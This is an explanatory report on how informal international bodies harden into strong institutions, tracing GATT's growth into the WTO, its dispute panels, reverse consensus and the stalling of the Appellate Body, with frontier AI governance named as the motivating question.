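# Informal international bodies that gradually hardened into strong institutions

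## What informal and hard mean for an international body

Governments manage ongoing cooperation through two broad kinds of body. A treaty organisation, such as NATO or the World Trade Organization (WTO), rests on a treaty that its members have ratified, and it has a secretariat, or permanent staff. An informal body is a standing group of governments or officials that has no founding treaty and whose decisions do not legally bind its members. Examples include the Group of Seven (G7), the regular summit of large industrial democracies, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards.

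Many informal international bodies stay informal, but some acquire detailed rules, staff, inspections and penalties over years or decades, until even a powerful member finds them difficult to ignore. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a set of trade rules from 1947 with no organisation of its own. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995 and had a tribunal from the start to interpret its agreements. These histories matter again because governments have started to build loose international bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The main questions for the cases that follow are what caused each step from a loose body to a strong one, and whether the same path could work for frontier AI.

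### Where the line falls

Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, distinguish formal from informal organisations by what holds them together and how much structure they have. A formal organisation has a treaty, at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or its equivalent. In an informal one, states meet repeatedly with a shared expectation about why they do so, but no independent secretariat works for them between meetings. Both are ideal types on a scale that runs from no organisation at all, through unspoken understandings, one-off communiqués and conference series, to the European Union, which can make and enforce rules centrally.

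Real bodies often don't fit neatly on this scale. The Basel Committee has a permanent secretariat, yet its standards have no legal force. GATT was a binding agreement but not formally an organisation. In *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020), Vabulas and Snidal narrowed their earlier definition to bodies whose delegates can make political commitments for their states, which excludes networks of technical officials. This report uses the wider definition above because specialists such as bank supervisors did much of the work in the cases below.

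### Why governments choose informality

A treaty makes a state's promise more believable because the state stakes its reputation on keeping it. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that governments often prefer informal agreements, which avoid a visible national pledge and a ratification fight at home. Negotiators can reach them quickly and quietly, and a government can later change or drop them. Informal agreements can still settle major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

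SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified, shows several of these advantages. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. That gave both sides working limits without a Senate vote. President Reagan kept criticising the treaty in public, and in June 1985, while restating the commitment, he accused the Soviets of violations and reserved a right to respond in proportion. The arrangement was thus easy to enter and to loosen. It was also ambiguous, and the administration argued for more than a year over what it had promised.

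Secrecy matters most in security affairs. States that export nuclear technology may want to publish their common standards while keeping the information needed to apply them away from governments that seek weapons. Vabulas and Snidal point out that informal bodies usually need no recorded votes and produce fewer documents. They also stress states' autonomy. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, has no headquarters, and each government decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise.

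The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose non-binding texts, or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, when this makes international promises, already hard to believe, even less credible. One explanation is that looser arrangements suit problems where governments are unsure of the facts or of each other, and so would rather not bind themselves. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) offers a less flattering explanation. Domestic politics may make a formal body unobtainable, or the officials who negotiate may prefer an informal one because it leaves them freer. When states disagree about how formal the body should be, power helps decide whose preference wins.

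The disagreement matters for the first of the two questions. If a body's form simply depends on the problem it handles, the body should harden when that problem becomes more difficult. If Roger is right, it may harden because a government changed or a strong state changed its position, even if the problem stayed the same.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives lawyers and political scientists the standard way to describe how "legal" an arrangement is. It uses three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

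*Obligation* means that a rule legally binds states. A state injured by a breach can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures, and a government can no longer defend itself by pointing only to its interests. Under a non-binding text, a state can complain and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues concede that nobody had settled whether this difference matters much in practice when no strong court or agency backs the rule. They take governments' careful wording of agreements as a sign that governments believe it does.

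Binding texts can be soft. The UN climate convention obliges its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but lets them take their own national priorities and circumstances into account. Most arms-control treaties let a state leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

*Precision* means that a rule leaves little room for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. It matters more between states than within them, because there is usually no court to fill the gaps and the governments that must obey a vague rule also interpret it. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, calls for the parties to "provide for high labor standards", and it would be hard to say what breaches that. But a precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example that a sign saying "drive slowly" may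 slow drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour more than a limit of 55 would.

*Delegation* means giving a third party, such as a panel or a secretariat, the power to interpret or apply rules. In disputes, the scale runs from weakest to strongest through bargaining between the parties, mediation, arbitration that the parties may reject (roughly the old GATT system), binding arbitration, and a court. Voting among members does not count as delegation. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) distinguishes delegation from joint decisions, which states in an informal body can take without handing authority to anyone else.

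Because the dimensions are independent, almost any mixture can occur. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was fairly precise but expressly not binding. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision and delegation can work against each other, because a rule that settles everything in advance leaves a third party little to decide. The United States relied on this in 1998, when it pressed for exact definitions of each crime that the planned International Criminal Court could try.

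Texts that fall short on these dimensions are often called soft law, though Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law* that scholars have never agreed on the concept. Here the term means only written international rules that states agree to follow but that are not legally binding.

### Three further features

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that they could ask whether legalization produces compliance. The exclusion is reasonable, but the definition alone is not enough to judge whether a body is strong, because a rule can be binding and precise even if nobody checks compliance with it.

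Three more features fill most of that gap. Staff and budget determine whether anyone works on the rules between meetings. Review of compliance determines whether members find out who is keeping the rules. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010) describes missing information about performance as often a major barrier to cooperation. The last feature is consequences for non-compliance, whether from the body, other governments or private firms. The resulting list of six features was made for comparing the cases below. It is not an established scale, and it gives no feature a fixed weight. It leaves out compliance itself, for the reason Abbott and colleagues gave.

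| Feature | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | The text disclaims any legal duty | An unconditional duty in a ratified treaty |
| Precise rules | Nobody can tell what would count as a breach | Only narrow points remain open |
| Delegated decisions | Members bargain over every dispute | A court or panel gives binding rulings |
| Staff and budget | The host government takes the minutes | A permanent secretariat has secure funds |
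| Review of compliance | Members report on themselves, in private | Outsiders or other members inspect and publish |
| Consequences | An awkward meeting | Lost trade, finance or membership rights |

Hardening, then, is a lasting gain in one or more of these six features. A burst of activity that fades after a crisis does not count.

### A body that hardens unevenly

In a hypothetical Port Fire Forum, officials from twelve countries meet once a year to discuss fires on cargo ships. In its third year they agree on a voluntary checklist that sets a number of pumps for each deck and a drill every thirty days. Two years later one rich member pays for a four-person office, which organises peer review, in which members examine one another's laws and practice, usually with a published report. Marine insurers read the reports and soon charge 15 per cent more for ships registered in badly rated countries.

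The Forum has gained precise rules, staff, review and consequences for noncompliance. Its rules still create no legal obligation, and no third party can rule on what the checklist means. But a shipowner who ignores the checklist faces consequences every year, and shipowners lobby their governments to get a better rating. The checklist has become de facto binding, because the consequences of ignoring it are serious enough that most of those it addresses comply.

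Now suppose that a rival group of forty countries ratifies a Ship Fire Convention. Each party must "endeavour to promote" fire safety "in the light of national circumstances". The convention has no office and requires no reporting. It clearly imposes a stronger legal obligation than the Forum does, but it is weaker in practice because insurers cannot tell from it which ships are safe, and no government could easily show that another had broken it.

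The Forum's influence came from market pressure, the costs that investors, banks or trading partners (here, insurers) impose on those who do not comply. This pressure has limits that a treaty duty does not. Insurers will stop charging extra if the reviews turn out not to help predict fires. A country whose navy carries its own cargo and buys no foreign insurance can ignore the arrangement. Market pressure works where the target needs something from outsiders who have their own reason to care about the rule.

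### Growth is not hardening

The Forum could also expand from twelve members to sixty, meet every month and set up nine working groups without any change in the six features. It would be busier and better known, but it might find new rules harder to agree on if it decides by consensus, because any one of the sixty members could block a decision by objecting.

Informal bodies often take on more work without becoming formal. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* traces how states first used groups such as the G7 and the larger Group of 20 to handle crises, then came to use them for the continuing management of many global issues as well, though the groups still had no legal foundation or permanent secretariat. The number of informal bodies has also grown, from 27 in 1990 to over 140 by Manulak and Snidal's count in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*. This growth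 shows that governments like informal bodies, but not that the bodies are hardening.

Some arrangements harden in clear steps. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but mostly general convention, added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later, and then developed a procedure for dealing with members that failed to meet their obligations. Abbott and colleagues contrast it with the whaling regime, whose level of legalization stayed about the same, and with the move from fixed to floating exchange rates, during which legalization fell. Soft law is also not always a step toward hard law. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, show that hard and soft instruments often work against each other, and Vabulas and Snidal add that some governments use an informal body to stop a formal one from forming.

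### Why the stalled cases belong here

A report that covered only the bodies that became strong would mislead readers about why they did. For example, if every one of them hardened soon after a crisis, the crisis would look like the cause. Readers would not learn whether the bodies that stalled had also gone through crises, in which case a crisis alone could not explain the difference.

For this reason the cases include the export-control clubs and the forest talks. The clubs are groups of supplier states that have coordinated limits on sensitive exports for decades without a treaty. The forest talks produced a statement of principles in 1992 with "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. Staying informal is also the usual outcome. Of the 149 informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal identified, 94 were still purely informal and only 11 had gained both a treaty and a secretariat. Staying informal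 is not necessarily a failure, since a club that shares intelligence about weapons shipments may do its job better without published reviews.

Vabulas and Snidal warn that their search probably favoured bodies that leave records, so even a sample with stalled cases is likely to miss groups that met twice and vanished. A few histories are also not enough to measure how much each cause contributed, but they can disprove claims that are too simple. For example, a body that hardened without a crisis would show that a crisis is not necessary. A sponsor is a powerful state that proposes a step, pays for it or pressures others to accept it, and a body that stalled despite having one would show that a sponsor is not enough.

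## 1947–1986: GATT grows from a temporary agreement

GATT began as a stopgap. In 1945 the United States proposed an International Trade Organization (ITO) to deal with tariffs, employment, commodity agreements, economic development and business practices that restrict competition. Governments expected such a broad charter to take years to negotiate, and many mainly wanted lower tariffs soon, so they negotiated tariffs separately. In October 1947, 23 states agreed on some 45,000 tariff concessions covering about $10 billion of trade, and GATT was the set of rules that protected those concessions.

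GATT's central rules required each member to offer its lowest tariff on a product to every other member, keep to the tariff ceilings it had promised, and treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones once they had cleared customs. Without the last rule, a government could cut a tariff and then restore the same protection with an internal tax on imported goods alone.

### Why GATT was provisional

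The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the US president conclude trade agreements but not set up international organisations, and this authority lapsed unless Congress renewed it every three years. *Level Up* (Zapatero Miguel, 2020) explains that GATT's drafters therefore left out every organisational element and hurried to put the agreement into effect before the authority ran out.

Governments applied GATT through a Protocol of Provisional Application, which took effect on 1 January 1948. They applied the tariff commitments in full, but most of the other rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States, for example, went on charging extra duties on subsidised imports without showing, as GATT required, that the imports had injured an American industry. *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization*, a legal textbook, concludes that these exemptions had little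 lasting impact.

In March 1948, 53 countries signed the ITO's charter in Havana. Congress made clear that it would not approve the charter, and on 6 December 1950 the State Department announced that the ITO, which was meant to oversee GATT, would not go ahead. GATT could still have taken full legal effect if states with 85 per cent of the members' trade had formally accepted it, but Haiti was the only state that accepted it and remained a member. GATT stayed provisional for 47 years, though its rules still bound governments through the protocol.

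### Staff and a council without a new treaty

The governments at Havana had created an Interim Commission for the ITO to prepare for the new body. GATT had no staff of its own, and the commission's small staff, under a British official named Eric Wyndham White, organised its next two rounds of tariff talks, in 1949 and 1950. After the ITO failed, they stayed on as GATT's secretariat. No legislature had to approve this. Congress declared in 1951 that it neither approved nor disapproved of GATT, and until 1968 it paid the American share of GATT's costs from a budget line for international conferences.

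Members used Article XXV of GATT, which provided for their representatives to meet "from time to time" to take joint action, as the legal basis for further additions. In 1951 they used the article to set up a committee that prepared their agendas and handled business between sessions.

At a session in 1954 and 1955, trade diplomats tried again to give GATT a proper legal foundation. They drafted a treaty for an Organization for Trade Cooperation, a more modest body than the ITO. It too needed governments' formal acceptance, and the plan lapsed when Congress did not approve it. The diplomats went back to steps that members could take by themselves. In 1955 they created the post of Executive Secretary for Wyndham White, who had been doing the job informally for years. In 1960 they replaced the committee with a permanent Council of Representatives, which could act for the members between their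 full sessions.

### From working parties to panels

GATT's drafters had included few procedures for disputes because the ITO charter contained detailed ones. Article XXII required members to consult one another. Article XXIII let a member complain that another had "nullified or impaired" a benefit it expected from the agreement. The members collectively then had to investigate and make a recommendation or ruling, and in serious cases they could let the complainant withdraw trade concessions in return. Neither article specified who would hear the case.

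At first, the chairman of the session ruled on disputes. *The WTO as a Legal System* (Palmeter, 2000) describes the first ruling, in August 1948, when the Dutch delegation asked whether a rule against discrimination covered consular taxes. The chairman answered in one sentence that it did. But India objected to one of his rulings in a dispute with Pakistan, and members turned to working parties, small groups of governments that included the two in dispute. These groups could take a long time because they looked for a solution that both sides could accept. A dispute between France and Brazil over internal taxes stayed on the agenda from 1949 to 1957.

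In 1950, a working party on an Australian fertiliser subsidy let the disputing governments join the discussion, but only the three outsiders (the United States, Norway and the United Kingdom) made the decision. In 1952, with twelve complaints waiting, the Norwegian chairman Johan Melander proposed that one group hear them all. A few days later he began to call it a panel. None of its members came from a major trading power, and the disputing governments could neither vote nor be in the room when it decided.

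The secretariat seems to have wanted the panel procedure most. Zapatero Miguel quotes the legal writer Rosine Plank, who called the panel "almost a conspiracy" by the secretariat to weaken the larger powers' control over working parties. Interviews by the legal historian Robert Hudec suggest that the secretariat also drafted most of the early reports. Members accepted the new procedure without a treaty or much debate.

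### The Tokyo Round and the legal office

Panels then fell out of use between 1964 and 1970. The European Economic Community, later the European Community (EC), which began in 1958, wanted flexibility because its farm policy and its trade preferences for overseas territories fitted badly with GATT's rules. Newly independent developing countries were also joining and asking for better access to rich countries' markets.

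The United States pressed for a revival in the 1970s. Tariffs had fallen, but other barriers, such as product standards and subsidies, were undoing part of the benefit. Rules on these barriers often required changes in domestic law, which gave Congress a say. Congress had already refused to accept an anti-dumping code and a customs agreement from the previous round of talks, saying that American negotiators had exceeded their mandate. Other governments complained that they had to negotiate twice, first with the negotiators and then with Congress. To address this, the Trade Act of 1974 created a "fast track", under which Congress promised to vote yes or no by a set deadline, without amendments.

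The Tokyo Round (1973–79) produced codes on subsidies, anti-dumping duties, technical standards, government purchasing and other matters. Each code bound only the governments that chose to accept it. The codes made the rules more precise, but they also made the system more fragmented because they had their own dispute procedures.

The round also produced an understanding on handling disputes. The EC opposed any reform of the procedure but agreed to write down the existing practice. The members adopted the text by decision in November 1979, so nobody had to ratify it. In 1982 ministers added that a government that lost a case must, within a reasonable period, report what it had done or explain why it had done nothing.

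Olivier Long, who ran GATT from 1968 to 1980, believed that "legalism does not contribute to trade liberalization". Under his successor, Arthur Dunkel, the secretariat set up its first legal office in the early 1980s. Panel members, mostly diplomats, now faced harder legal questions. When a 1981 panel report cleared Spain's rules on soybean oil, for instance, GATT's members in effect set it aside. Because the office was an internal change, no parliament had to approve it.

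### How a losing government could block a ruling

By the early 1980s a dispute ran as follows:

1. The complaining government asked the other for consultations.
2. If these failed, it asked the Council to set up a panel.
3. The two sides agreed on the question for the panel and on its three or five members.
4. The panel took written and oral arguments, usually in two or three meetings, and showed both sides a draft.
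5. The panel sent its report to the Council, which had to adopt it before it became an official ruling.
6. If the loser did not comply, the winner could ask the members for permission to withdraw trade concessions.

The Council decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision, including the defendant. Palmeter points out that a defendant could refuse to consult, oppose the creation of a panel, reject the panel's members or the question it was given, stop the adoption of its report and finally veto the penalty.

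The best-known example concerns DISC, a US tax break for exporters. A panel found that it broke GATT's rules, and the United States blocked the report for four years. Three European governments did the same with reports against their own tax practices. In December 1981 the Council adopted all four reports, together with an understanding that in effect cleared the Europeans. The United States later replaced its law, but much of the problem remained.

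Blocking was still the exception. The WTO's *GATT disputes*, a 2018 study based partly on internal archives, counts 136 reports between 1948 and 1995. Members adopted 96 of them, and the losing side blocked 28. Governments that often brought complaints had a reason not to wreck the procedure. Losing could even be useful, since a minister who had to remove a popular trade barrier could blame GATT.

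### Hudec's count of complaints and compliance

*A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) tried to measure how well the system worked. It found 207 cases from 1948 to the end of 1989 in which a government publicly invoked GATT's procedures for a legal ruling against another. Of these, 88 led to a ruling, the defendant settled or conceded in 64, and the complainant withdrew or gave up in the other 55.

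The complainant won 68 of the 88 rulings, and the result is known for 67 of those. The offending measure disappeared completely in 45 cases, although in eight of them for reasons unrelated to the ruling. The defendant partly corrected it in 15 more, and the other seven rulings failed. The measure was therefore at least partly corrected or removed in 90 per cent of the 67 cases.

The team then widened the test to all complaints that it considered legally valid, adding settled cases and nine that the complainant had abandoned because GATT seemed unlikely to help. On this count 123 of 139 valid complaints, or 88 per cent, brought some correction. The average hides a large change over time:

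| Period | Complaints | Rulings | Rulings for the complainant | Valid complaints that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 21 | 15 | 1 of 38 |
| 1960s | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 of 7 |
| 1970s | 32 | 15 | 8 | 1 of 19 |
| 1980s | 115 | 47 | 40 | 14 of 75 |

The system thus failed more often just as governments began to use it heavily. Hudec and colleagues see this partly as a sign of growth. Early officials had avoided cases they could not win, while governments in the 1980s challenged trade barriers that had strong domestic political support. But some governments had become more willing to use trade restrictions to force concessions from others.

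The figures probably overstate GATT's success. The team counted every settled complaint as valid and at least partly successful, so settlements could hardly lower the success rate. It also counted the American response in the DISC case as partial satisfaction. It identified 27 complaints that governments had dropped under pressure or at an impasse, but had enough information to call only nine of them valid. If all 27 were valid, the success rate would fall from 88 to 78 per cent.

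The figures have a larger gap, because nobody can count the complaints that governments never made. Either the United States or the EC and its members took part in 190 of the 207 cases, and most GATT members never took part in any. A small country that kept quiet because it feared retaliation does not appear in the data. The figures therefore show how well the system served the governments that used it, but not whether governments generally obeyed GATT.

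### Officials or powerful members?

Zapatero Miguel credits GATT's growth mainly to a small community of trade diplomats and secretariat staff who built law through practice. The history of GATT's dispute panels supports his view. No government had asked for a court, but officials moved towards one by introducing a shortlist of neutral experts, a new name and separate tables for the two sides when they appeared before the panel. The procedure was already customary when members wrote it down in 1979.

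The other reading is that the United States and the EC tolerated rules that suited them. American officials had led the drafting of GATT, so enforcing it usually served American interests. Panels stopped when the EC wanted flexibility and returned when the United States pushed for them. The secretariat could not extend their use on its own. In 1955 it proposed trying panels on import restrictions that countries imposed to protect their currency reserves, but the governments declined. Of the seven rulings that failed, four were against the United States and one was against the EC.

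The second reading explains more about when GATT hardened and where the hardening stopped. There is no clear case in this period of officials imposing a step that either power firmly opposed. But power alone does not explain the form the steps took. The United States was GATT's strongest sponsor, yet its Congress defeated both attempts to create a formal organisation. Officials mostly kept what they could build without legislative approval, and the Tokyo Round codes needed a special procedure to get through Congress.

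### What GATT had gained by 1986

Obligation changed least because GATT had been legally binding from the start. It was still provisional, and the new codes bound only the governments that accepted them. The rules had become much more precise. GATT also had a permanent secretariat with a legal office, a Council that met between sessions, and panels of outsiders who could say which side was right. Compliance review was weaker because it relied largely on the losing government's own report.

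The consequences of breaking GATT's rules had hardly changed since 1947. The members could authorise a penalty only if the government facing it did not object. That veto was still in place in 1986, when governments opened the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that led to the WTO.

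## 1986–2026: The World Trade Organization replaces GATT

When governments opened the Uruguay Round in September 1986, ministers promised to "improve and strengthen the rules and the procedures" for disputes, but they did not plan to create a court. Four years earlier, they had said that the 1979 understanding on disputes should remain the basic framework. The round also covered farm goods, services and intellectual property. It ended in April 1994 in Marrakesh, where ministers signed the treaty that created the WTO. The WTO opened in January 1995 with a tribunal whose rulings a losing government could not block.

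For *The Creation of the Multilateral Trade Court*, Elsig and Eckhardt (2015) interviewed former GATT officials who had followed the talks closely. The officials said nobody could have foreseen this result at the start, and one recalled of the appeal court, "I couldn't believe it myself".

### How the package came together

Talks on settling disputes began in 1987. In April 1989 GATT's members gave every complainant a provisional right to a panel. A defendant could no longer block a case at the start, though it could still veto later steps.

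As binding panel reports became more likely, negotiators looked for protection against bad ones. They added an interim report, which let both sides challenge the panel's legal reasoning before the report became final. In December 1989 Canada suggested a standing review tribunal. This became the Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law. It has seven members, each with a four-year term that the WTO's members can renew once (Picciotto 2005, *The WTO's Appellate Body*).

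The plan for an organisation developed separately. GATT was still provisional, the Tokyo Round codes had their own dispute procedures, and the new agreements on services and intellectual property needed a body to administer them. Canada proposed a World Trade Organization in April 1990, and in July the EC proposed a similar body called the Multilateral Trade Organization. *Institutional Framework*, a chapter by a former director of the WTO's legal division, treats GATT's institutional weaknesses as a major reason for creating the WTO.

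On 20 December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, issued a draft of the whole package, with a charter for the organisation in an annex. The United States did not agree to the organisation until December 1993. Congress had defeated two earlier trade organisations, but this one was part of a large trade deal that Congress could not amend under fast-track rules. Congress approved the deal in late 1994.

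### Reverse consensus

Under GATT, a ruling took effect only if no member objected. WTO members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the government that won, agree to reject it. Lawyers call this reverse or negative consensus. The same rule applies to a complainant's request for a panel and a winner's request for permission to impose penalties.

As under GATT, the final penalty is the withdrawal of trade concessions, which the winner can seek if the two sides cannot agree on compensation. Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, counts close to 350 complaints in the WTO's first ten years, compared with the 207 that Hudec and colleagues found in GATT's first four decades. Members set up every panel a complainant requested and adopted every report, including some the losers strongly disliked.

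### The single undertaking

Most developing countries had stayed out of the optional Tokyo Round codes. The Uruguay Round largely ended this choice through the single undertaking, which required a government to accept the whole package or stay out of the WTO. By 2005, all but two of the more than thirty agreements bound every member.

GATT obliged the United States and the EC to give every GATT member their lowest tariffs, so a country could have refused the new agreements and kept its old benefits. To prevent this, negotiators made the WTO's version of GATT, known as GATT 1994, legally separate from the 1947 agreement. The United States and the EC could then join the WTO and withdraw from GATT 1947 with only sixty days' notice. Both did, and the old agreement ended after a short transition.

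The legal scholar Richard Steinberg argues that this withdrawal forced the package through. A developing country that disliked the intellectual property rules, for instance, had to accept them or lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Every government formally consented, but in Steinberg's view that is little evidence of how much choice they had.

This explains why weaker countries signed, but not why the two powers that designed the exit also accepted a court that could rule against them.

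### Section 301

An American law is part of the reason the WTO replaced GATT. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate other countries' trade practices and impose sanctions on its own judgement. The Omnibus Trade Act of 1988 encouraged American officials to use such measures more aggressively. A European negotiator told Elsig and Eckhardt that the act "became an obsession with people". American officials replied that they had to act alone because GATT was too weak.

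The United States was enforcing trade rules on its own, which gave other governments a reason to strengthen GATT. In the resulting bargain, as Pauwelyn describes it, the United States agreed to stop doing so, and the EC, Japan and others gave up their power to block rulings. Hudec judged that governments that would have preferred a more voluntary system had decided that unchecked American action was the greater danger. Article 23 of the new dispute rules requires members to bring complaints under WTO agreements to the WTO.

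Section 301 remained in force. In a case that ended in January 2000, a WTO panel let its core provisions stand only because the United States had promised not to use them in ways that broke Article 23.

### What negotiators had learned from old cases

Elsig and Eckhardt argue that negotiators judged the proposed court by their own record under GATT. They used the case data of Hudec and colleagues, GATT documents and interviews with people who had taken part. The records of the two main powers in the 1980s differed sharply:

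| 1980–89 | European Community | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints it faced | 36 | 38 |
| Rulings it won as defendant | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Lost rulings it complied with | 13 of 14 | 6 of 10 |
| Complaints it brought | 26 | 39 |
| Rulings it won as complainant | 10 of 12 | 15 of 16 |
| Cases it won in which the loser complied | 8 of 10 | 14 of 15 |

The United States nearly always won the cases it brought, so delay was its main problem. The EC had blocked panel reports for long periods in three cases the United States had won, on pasta, canned fruit and citrus. American negotiators therefore wanted automatic decisions and strict deadlines. According to colleagues, their chief negotiator expected the United States to be the complainant.

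The EC started from the opposite position. It lost nearly every ruling as a defendant, and other countries often challenged its farm policy. It also withdrew 14 of its own 26 complaints, some of which it had filed only to discourage others from suing.

A dispute over oilseeds helped to change the EC's mind. In the early 1960s the EC had agreed to remove its tariffs on oilseeds such as soybeans, but it later subsidised its own growers so heavily that American exports fell in the early 1980s, by some estimates by about $1 billion a year. The United States complained in 1988 and won in December 1989. One of the panellists, Pierre Pescatore, a former judge at the European Court of Justice, thought the EC's defence "wrong and ridiculous", in the words of a European negotiator. He afterwards met the president of the European Commission and other senior officials.

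Trade and farm officials had handled the EC's cases without the Commission's lawyers until the Commission put its Legal Service in charge of litigation. The head of the new litigation group also joined the talks in Geneva. The EC then won several cases, including two against the United States, one over government purchasing and one over tuna. One negotiator recalled that these victories overcame much of the remaining resistance in Brussels. The EC came to support the Appellate Body strongly and accepted automatic rulings late in the talks.

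It still insisted on an exception for disputes like the oilseeds case, in which a government breaks no rule but undercuts a benefit it has promised. Recommendations in such cases are not automatically binding, and the two sides have more control over the process.

South Korea's position also changed with the cases it faced. At first it favoured mediation and voluntary arbitration. Once automatic rulings looked likely, it asked members to consider political and social factors when setting deadlines for compliance. It was then facing three complaints about its beef imports and needed more time to comply with the results.

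GATT had never had an appellate body, so past cases were a poor guide to how the WTO's Appellate Body would work. An American negotiator admitted that "no one had any idea what would happen" after a panel had ruled. Almost all the negotiators expected appeals to be rare, but they became common. The United States, which was never enthusiastic, had wanted them only in "extraordinary cases".

This evidence shows how negotiators reasoned more clearly than it shows how much their experience mattered. Many of the interviews took place some fifteen years after the talks, when people already knew how the court had turned out. Judging by the case record alone, one would also have expected European opposition to last, so the explanation depends heavily on the oilseeds dispute and a few later wins. But there is good evidence against one rival theory, that American officials wanted a court in order to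 constrain Congress. If that had been their aim, the 1988 act should have changed their position, and Elsig and Eckhardt found that it did not.

### One tax dispute under both systems

The dispute over DISC, the American tax break for exporters, allows a comparison of GATT and the WTO. In 1984 Congress replaced DISC with a tax exemption for Foreign Sales Corporations (FSCs), foreign subsidiaries through which American companies sold their exports. The Europeans challenged the exemption at the WTO in 1997.

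| Step | DISC, under GATT | FSC, under the WTO |
|---|---|---|
| European complaint | 1973 | November 1997 |
| Ruling against the United States | November 1976 | October 1999, upheld on appeal in February 2000 |
| Adoption by members | December 1981, with an understanding that qualified it | March 2000 |
| American response | A new tax break in 1984 | A new tax break in November 2000, which the Appellate Body rejected in January 2002 |
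| Penalty | None | Arbitrators allowed about $4 billion a year in August 2002, and European tariffs began in March 2004 |
| Outcome | The Europeans let the matter rest until 1997 | Congress repealed the tax break in October 2004 and ended the last exemptions in May 2006 |

Both times, the United States tried to keep the tax break under a different law. Under GATT this worked for more than a decade. Under the WTO, the replacement law led to a second ruling and then a penalty, and the United States could block neither. But the WTO process was slow, and exporters kept at least part of the tax break for more than eight years after the complaint.

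The political scientist Bernhard Zangl compared the disputes in this pair and three other pairs, and concluded that the more court-like procedure did change how governments behaved. Pairing is a sensible method because it holds the subject and the opponents roughly constant, but other things still vary. Between 1981 and 2004, for example, the EC gained skilled trade lawyers and American tax politics changed. Four pairs can show that a stronger procedure may alter the course of a dispute, but not how often it does so or whether it would help a small country whose tariffs would hardly hurt the United States.

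### Did law replace politics?

Pauwelyn, who worked as a lawyer in the WTO secretariat, thinks that law and politics grew together over this history and that each made the other possible. In his view, describing it as steady progress from politics to law leaves out half of what happened.

GATT's text let members take most decisions, including those on disputes, by simple majority. Governments could accept this, he argues, because the rules had many exceptions and were easy to escape. As the rules became harder to escape, governments wanted more control over them, and deciding by consensus became normal. No defendant blocked the creation of a panel until 1972. The veto that the WTO removed from disputes therefore developed as GATT grew.

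Governments gave up their veto over dispute rulings but strengthened their veto over new rules. The WTO treaty keeps consensus as the normal way to make decisions and requires it for any change to the dispute procedure. Members voted only once in the WTO's first ten years, on Ecuador's entry. Pauwelyn argues that governments could accept automatically binding rulings only because no new obligation could arise without their consent.

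He infers much of this from what a sensible government would want, and the negotiators Elsig and Eckhardt interviewed talked more about old cases than about voting rules. But there is some direct evidence. In 1994 the trade lawyer John Jackson cited consensus decisions and the Appellate Body when he assured the Senate that the WTO would not infringe American sovereignty.

When members disliked the judges' reading of a rule, they could rarely agree to rewrite it, and many rules were open to dispute. Picciotto disagrees with the common view that WTO law is precise, pointing out that negotiators had often covered disagreements with vague wording. When Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos products, for instance, the judges had to decide whether building materials with asbestos were "like" those with other fibres, a question that dictionary definitions could not settle.

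In 2005 Pauwelyn warned that making the WTO even more law-based without more political support might push its most powerful members to leave. The United States stayed but disabled the court.

### The Appellate Body stops working

The negotiators had kept ordinary consensus for choosing the Appellate Body's members, so any one government could block an appointment. The United States complained that the body had overstepped its mandate and blocked all new appointments from 2017. Administrations of both parties continued the policy. Each appeal needs three members, and when two of the last three finished their terms in December 2019, the body could no longer hear new cases.

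Because the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, losing governments have regained something close to the veto they held under GATT. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the case then "goes into the void", as the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending.

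In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. Its members promise to send appeals against one another to arbitrators under an existing clause of the WTO's dispute rules. In EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, Okonjo-Iweala counted 61 WTO members in the arrangement but only two completed appeals. She argued that its main value is the promise not to block rulings by appealing to the defunct body. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement doesn't cover disputes with it.

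Talks on reforming the WTO have run since 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Okonjo-Iweala said in late 2026 that they were moving "much more slowly than we'd like". On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the selection of judges for the 100th time, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026).

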